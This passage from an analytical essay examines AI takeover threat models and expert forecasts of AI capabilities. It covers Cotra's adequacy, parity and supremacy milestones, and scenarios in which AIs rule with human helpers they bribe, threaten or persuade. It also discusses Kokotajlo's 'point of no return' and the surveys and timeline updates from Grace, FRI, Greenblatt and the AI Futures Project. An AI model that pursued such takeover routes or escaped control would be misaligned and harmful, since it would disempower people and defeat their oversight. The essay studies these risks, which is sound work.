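Farming hasn't even reached adequacy. Without machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters can't run a farm by themselves. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 results a year with people and AI, 30 with AI alone and 20 with people alone. Removing the people would cut its output by 70% and removing the AI would cut it by 80%, so the laboratory has passed parity, even though people are still very valuable there.

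AI has supremacy in chess. The best a person can do is agree with the program's moves, so involving one adds cost but no skill. Adequacy, where AI can only just keep a field's work going, is harder to recognize because nobody would hand the whole field to AI at that point.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, power stations and everything else AI needs to run. Progress in research could lead to progress in production, because AIs that had reached supremacy in research could probably design successors that learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. People would then have to build enough robots and put the AIs in charge of them.

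Cotra thinks that if AI reached supremacy in production, people would be worse than useless at almost any physical task with a measurable result. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. This argument supports premise 4 much more strongly than Karnofsky's calculation does, because it doesn't depend on how many copies there are or how well they can hide. But supremacy in production goes well beyond doing most work and is close to the all-work reading, so the argument can't show that AI could take over as soon as it could do most jobs.

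### Ruling with human help

AIs could take control without being self-sufficient, but if they killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would soon stop working. Human rulers depend on other people for food and electricity, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could rule securely while people still did essential physical work. After taking over, the AIs could become self-sufficient by paying or forcing people to build what they needed.

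The people doing this work might not know who they were working for. When critics object that AIs have no bodies, Amodei replies that people already do many things for people they have never met. AIs could also control existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots.

People disagree about how many human helpers the AIs would need. Cotra asks whether an AI population could survive with a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and followed instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks a society run this way could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would need tens of millions of people. The work is spread across the world, in mines, forests and crawl spaces. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

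When pressed, Lee still thought that thousands of people would be too few, even if robots did most of the work, but did not settle on an exact number. A rough calculation supports this. If AI depends on 30 million workers and robots take over 99% of their work, the remaining 1% equals 300,000 full-time jobs. Even more people would be needed if they couldn't travel between sites.

The number of human helpers AIs need affects how easily people could resist. AIs that needed only a few hundred could probably find enough people to bribe, threaten or persuade. If they needed tens of millions, they would have to govern something like a country, and a large strike could cut off their electricity. Dictators have ruled millions of unwilling people, but only with the help of loyal soldiers and police. AIs that controlled enough armed drones might not need that help, so robots that can guard a power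 station could matter for a takeover even before robots can do the repairs there.

Cotra wants researchers to map every step in producing AI, work out how many people the process depends on, and track how that number changes. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running.

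## What forecasters and surveyed researchers expect

Many people have forecast when AI will become good at research, strategy and most ordinary jobs. Their forecasts show whether people who follow the field closely expect these abilities to arrive together, and how they think one would lead to the next. The forecasts can't settle whether the abilities will arrive together, because nobody can yet observe the order in which they develop.

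### Growth figures as a warning

Forecasters have often defined advanced AI by its effect on the economy, for example as software that could make world growth ten times as fast. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that growth is a poor guide to the danger from AI. He thought it matters less than the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce that danger.

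The argument covers two cases. If the strategically important skills arrive together, AI goes from doing nothing important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. The point of no return then probably comes shortly before growth speeds up. If the skills arrive separately, the ones that speed up growth could come years before or after the dangerous ones. In either case, people who rely on growth figures for a warning may wait too long.

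The first branch requires AI's skills to arrive quickly as well as together. If they improved slowly, mediocre AI could help a little with every job for years, and growth could pick up before any AI was dangerous. A takeover also has to be quicker than ordinary business. Kokotajlo thinks it could be, because firms have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, while an AI might only have to convince officials that its safety measures work. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett added that technologies such as the steam engine can even lower output at first, because firms have to reorganize before they benefit.

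According to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Paul Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because companies would develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products. Companies could then sell these products for months or years before substantially better models appeared. The first branch is also weaker if a takeover requires large numbers of robots and factories, because building them would raise measured growth.

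The second branch is a weaker claim and harder to fault. One reason the dangerous skills might come before growth is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive AI. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, about 300 times the average American wage. Few employers would use it for bookkeeping, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for an AI that could outmaneuver its rivals.

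At $10,000 an hour, however, a million dollars a day buys only about four copies running around the clock. That rules out Karnofsky's route to a takeover, which relies on hundreds of millions of copies. The AI would have to be exceptionally good at politics instead, and there is less evidence about AI's skill at that than at research or hacking. So an AI too expensive to replace most workers could still take over, but only if it were much better at strategy than a typical professional.

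Kokotajlo disputes the objection that some growth should come first because AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be dangerous. He argues that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, which could easily include enough for at least one route to disaster. How likely that is depends on how many skills each route needs. Suppose AI has automated a random 30% of tasks and each route needs three particular ones. Then any one route has a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of being open, and there is about a 24% chance that at least one of ten unrelated routes is open. The chance is higher if dangerous tasks are easier for AI than most, as hacking seems to be, and lower if every route needs the same difficult skill.

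Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but the world economy was still growing at roughly its ancient pace. Growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Individual conquests could be fast, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

The precedent shows that a group can gain lasting dominance without first transforming the world economy. It is weaker evidence about an AI with uneven skills, because the conquerors had the full range of human abilities and needed an edge in only a few things, such as ships and weapons. In the Americas, epidemics also killed much of the population they were fighting. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the analogy is far from perfect, and that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. His argument is a good reason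 not to rely on growth figures, but we can't tell from it which abilities will come first.

### Two questions with very different answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported an earlier survey with the same two questions.

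| Survey | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation are 69 years apart. The two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

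*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, suggests that the second date is later because reaching it also requires employers to deploy the technology. That can't be the intended reason, because respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out several differences in how they asked the two questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for four specific occupations and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which probably made them think about hard cases. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

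Even a small change in the format of a question makes a large difference to the answers. Some respondents were asked for the number of years until a given probability was reached, and others for the probability within a given number of years. For all tasks, the first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

The raw answers, reexamined in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), show a gap between tasks and occupations in both question formats. When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

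Adamczewski recommends treating the two questions as versions of one and pooling the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. This avoids picking whichever date suits an argument. Adamczewski found that six of seven academic works that quoted either result gave only the earlier date, for tasks. But a pooled date also hides how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

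Both questions ask when machines could do every task or every job, whereas the most-work reading of premise 1 requires only that AI can do most work. AI might be able to do that decades earlier, so quoting 2047 or 2116 as the date when AI will do most jobs misreports the survey.

### Where AI researchers placed their own job

The order in which respondents placed different jobs is more informative than the dates. The group that answered the question about occupations also gave dates for four specific jobs, putting retail salesperson first, then truck driver, surgeon and finally AI researcher. All four questions used the same format, so differences in wording can't explain the order.

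Taken at face value, this contradicts premise 3, because it implies AI could do a lot of ordinary work before it could do AI research. Respondents expected AI to be capable of a task close to hacking much sooner, giving it at least an even chance of being able to find and patch a security flaw in widely used software within ten years. They expected AI to take longer to become able to carry out a machine learning study and write a publishable paper about it.

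Researchers may have predicted that their own job would be automated late because they know its difficulties better than those of other jobs. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they chose computer and mathematical jobs most often, 91 times, compared with 49 for management. They also predicted that the job of AI researcher would be automated later than "all tasks", which is inconsistent if research is a task.

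Their views on AI research were also changing faster than those on the other jobs. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for automating the job of AI researcher became about 22 years earlier in one version of the question. The date became about 6 years earlier for surgeons and 3.5 years earlier for retail salespeople, and it hardly changed for truck drivers. All these answers predate the AI agents that now do much of the engineering work at AI companies, so the order of the jobs could well be different today.

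Another survey question bears on premise 4. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be *vastly* better at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty. Most respondents therefore did not expect Bostrom's kind of superintelligence to follow quickly. This matters less for Karnofsky's scenario, where AIs of roughly human ability are enough.

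### A slower view from 2026

A more recent panel was also cautious in its April and May 2026 forecasts, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's definition of AGI is close to the remote-work reading. It requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

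The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it won't happen this century moves the experts' median date to the late 2050s, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% and the overall chance therefore reaches 50% (0.5/0.8 = 0.625).

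The panel seems to have underestimated progress in software. It also predicted the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. AI could do 1.5-hour tasks at that rate when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress the experts expected in eight months had happened within three weeks.

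That mistake doesn't show that 2050 is too late for every kind of office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts could be predicting too late a date for software work and still be right that some occupations will take decades to automate. Even then, AI could become able to take over much sooner, because that doesn't require the ability to do every job.

### Research first, then the rest

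Some forecasters who study AI risk full time expect much earlier dates, which they give separately for different fields. In the spring 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives his median dates alongside Cotra's. Both use Cotra's milestone of parity, the point when AI matters more to a field than all the people in it.

| Forecaster | Parity in AI research | Parity in a wider set of fields |
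|---|---|---|
| Cotra | early 2030 | mid-2032, for AI production |
| Greenblatt | early 2031 | late 2034, for AI production and winning wars |

Greenblatt's later milestone covers mining, construction and manufacturing as well as hacking, strategy, tactics and logistics. AIs that reached it would have many of the abilities needed for a takeover. So both forecasters expect AI to become capable of AI research first and to gain the physical and military abilities a few years later.

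Cotra's medians are about two and a half years apart and Greenblatt's are more than three and a half, but the gap each of them expects is probably shorter. Redwood Research's essay explains that the difference between two medians usually overstates the typical delay, because each step has some chance of taking a very long time and the second date is late if *either* step is slow.

As an exaggerated example, suppose that AI research parity has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and otherwise takes 20, and that the next milestone then independently takes another 2 or 20 years with the same probabilities. The median for the first milestone is 2 years. Both steps take 2 years only 36% of the time, so the median for the second milestone is 22 years. The medians are 20 years apart, although the median delay between the milestones is only 2 years.

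Greenblatt's median date for AI that beats top experts at essentially all work that doesn't require a body is about 3.5 years after the median date for research parity. But if research parity comes before 2035, Greenblatt's median for the delay between the two is only about 1.75 years. Early arrival is a sign that AI is progressing fast, so the delay should be even shorter if research parity comes in 2028.

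These forecasts support a version of the joint-arrival premise in which AI first becomes good at research and then speeds up progress on everything else.

In January 2026, Cotra also gave the chances of several extreme outcomes by the end of the year, in Planned Obsolescence:

| Outcome by the end of 2026 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research at the leading company | 10% |
| AI that beats the world's top expert in any field | 5% |
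| Self-sufficient AI | 2.5% |
| Loss of control that even the US military could not reverse | 0.5% |

Cotra's main route to each of the later outcomes starts with automated research in the middle of the year. If each outcome happens only when the one above it does, Cotra's forecasts imply about an even chance that automated research leads to AI that beats top experts before the year ends, and about an even chance that such AI becomes self-sufficient by then. The last figure also depends on whether the AIs would try to escape control, so it is not an estimate of their ability to take over.

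### The forecast for 2027

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates than before.

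Three months later, the group revised its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), predicting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. With such AI, roughly, a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

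The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. They then tried several ways of extending recent trends:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
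|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the rise in how much workers say AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does | late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's earlier model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods rely heavily on recent evidence from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2, close to what Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. The model was badly wrong in August and could be wrong in the other direction in November.

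On the other hand, Cotra and Greenblatt made their estimates before METR's report, so the dates they predict may now be too late. The three forecasts also aren't independent. Greenblatt uses Cotra's milestones and gives separate dates for the AI Futures Project's milestones to make comparison easier, and all three forecasts draw on METR's measurements.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, the order in which AI gains these abilities will matter much less, because AI could master the rest of white-collar work within months of mastering AI research, leaving governments almost no time to respond in between. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is closer to the truth, AI could be better than people at research or hacking for many years while still being unable to do other office jobs.

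None of these forecasts gives a separate date for strategic planning. Grace and colleagues did not include a strategist among their four occupations. Greenblatt combines strategy with mining and manufacturing, and Lifland and colleagues combine it with all other white-collar work. Researchers could test premise 3 by asking the same people, in the same format, when AI could do half of all work by value and when it could do each of the three jobs.
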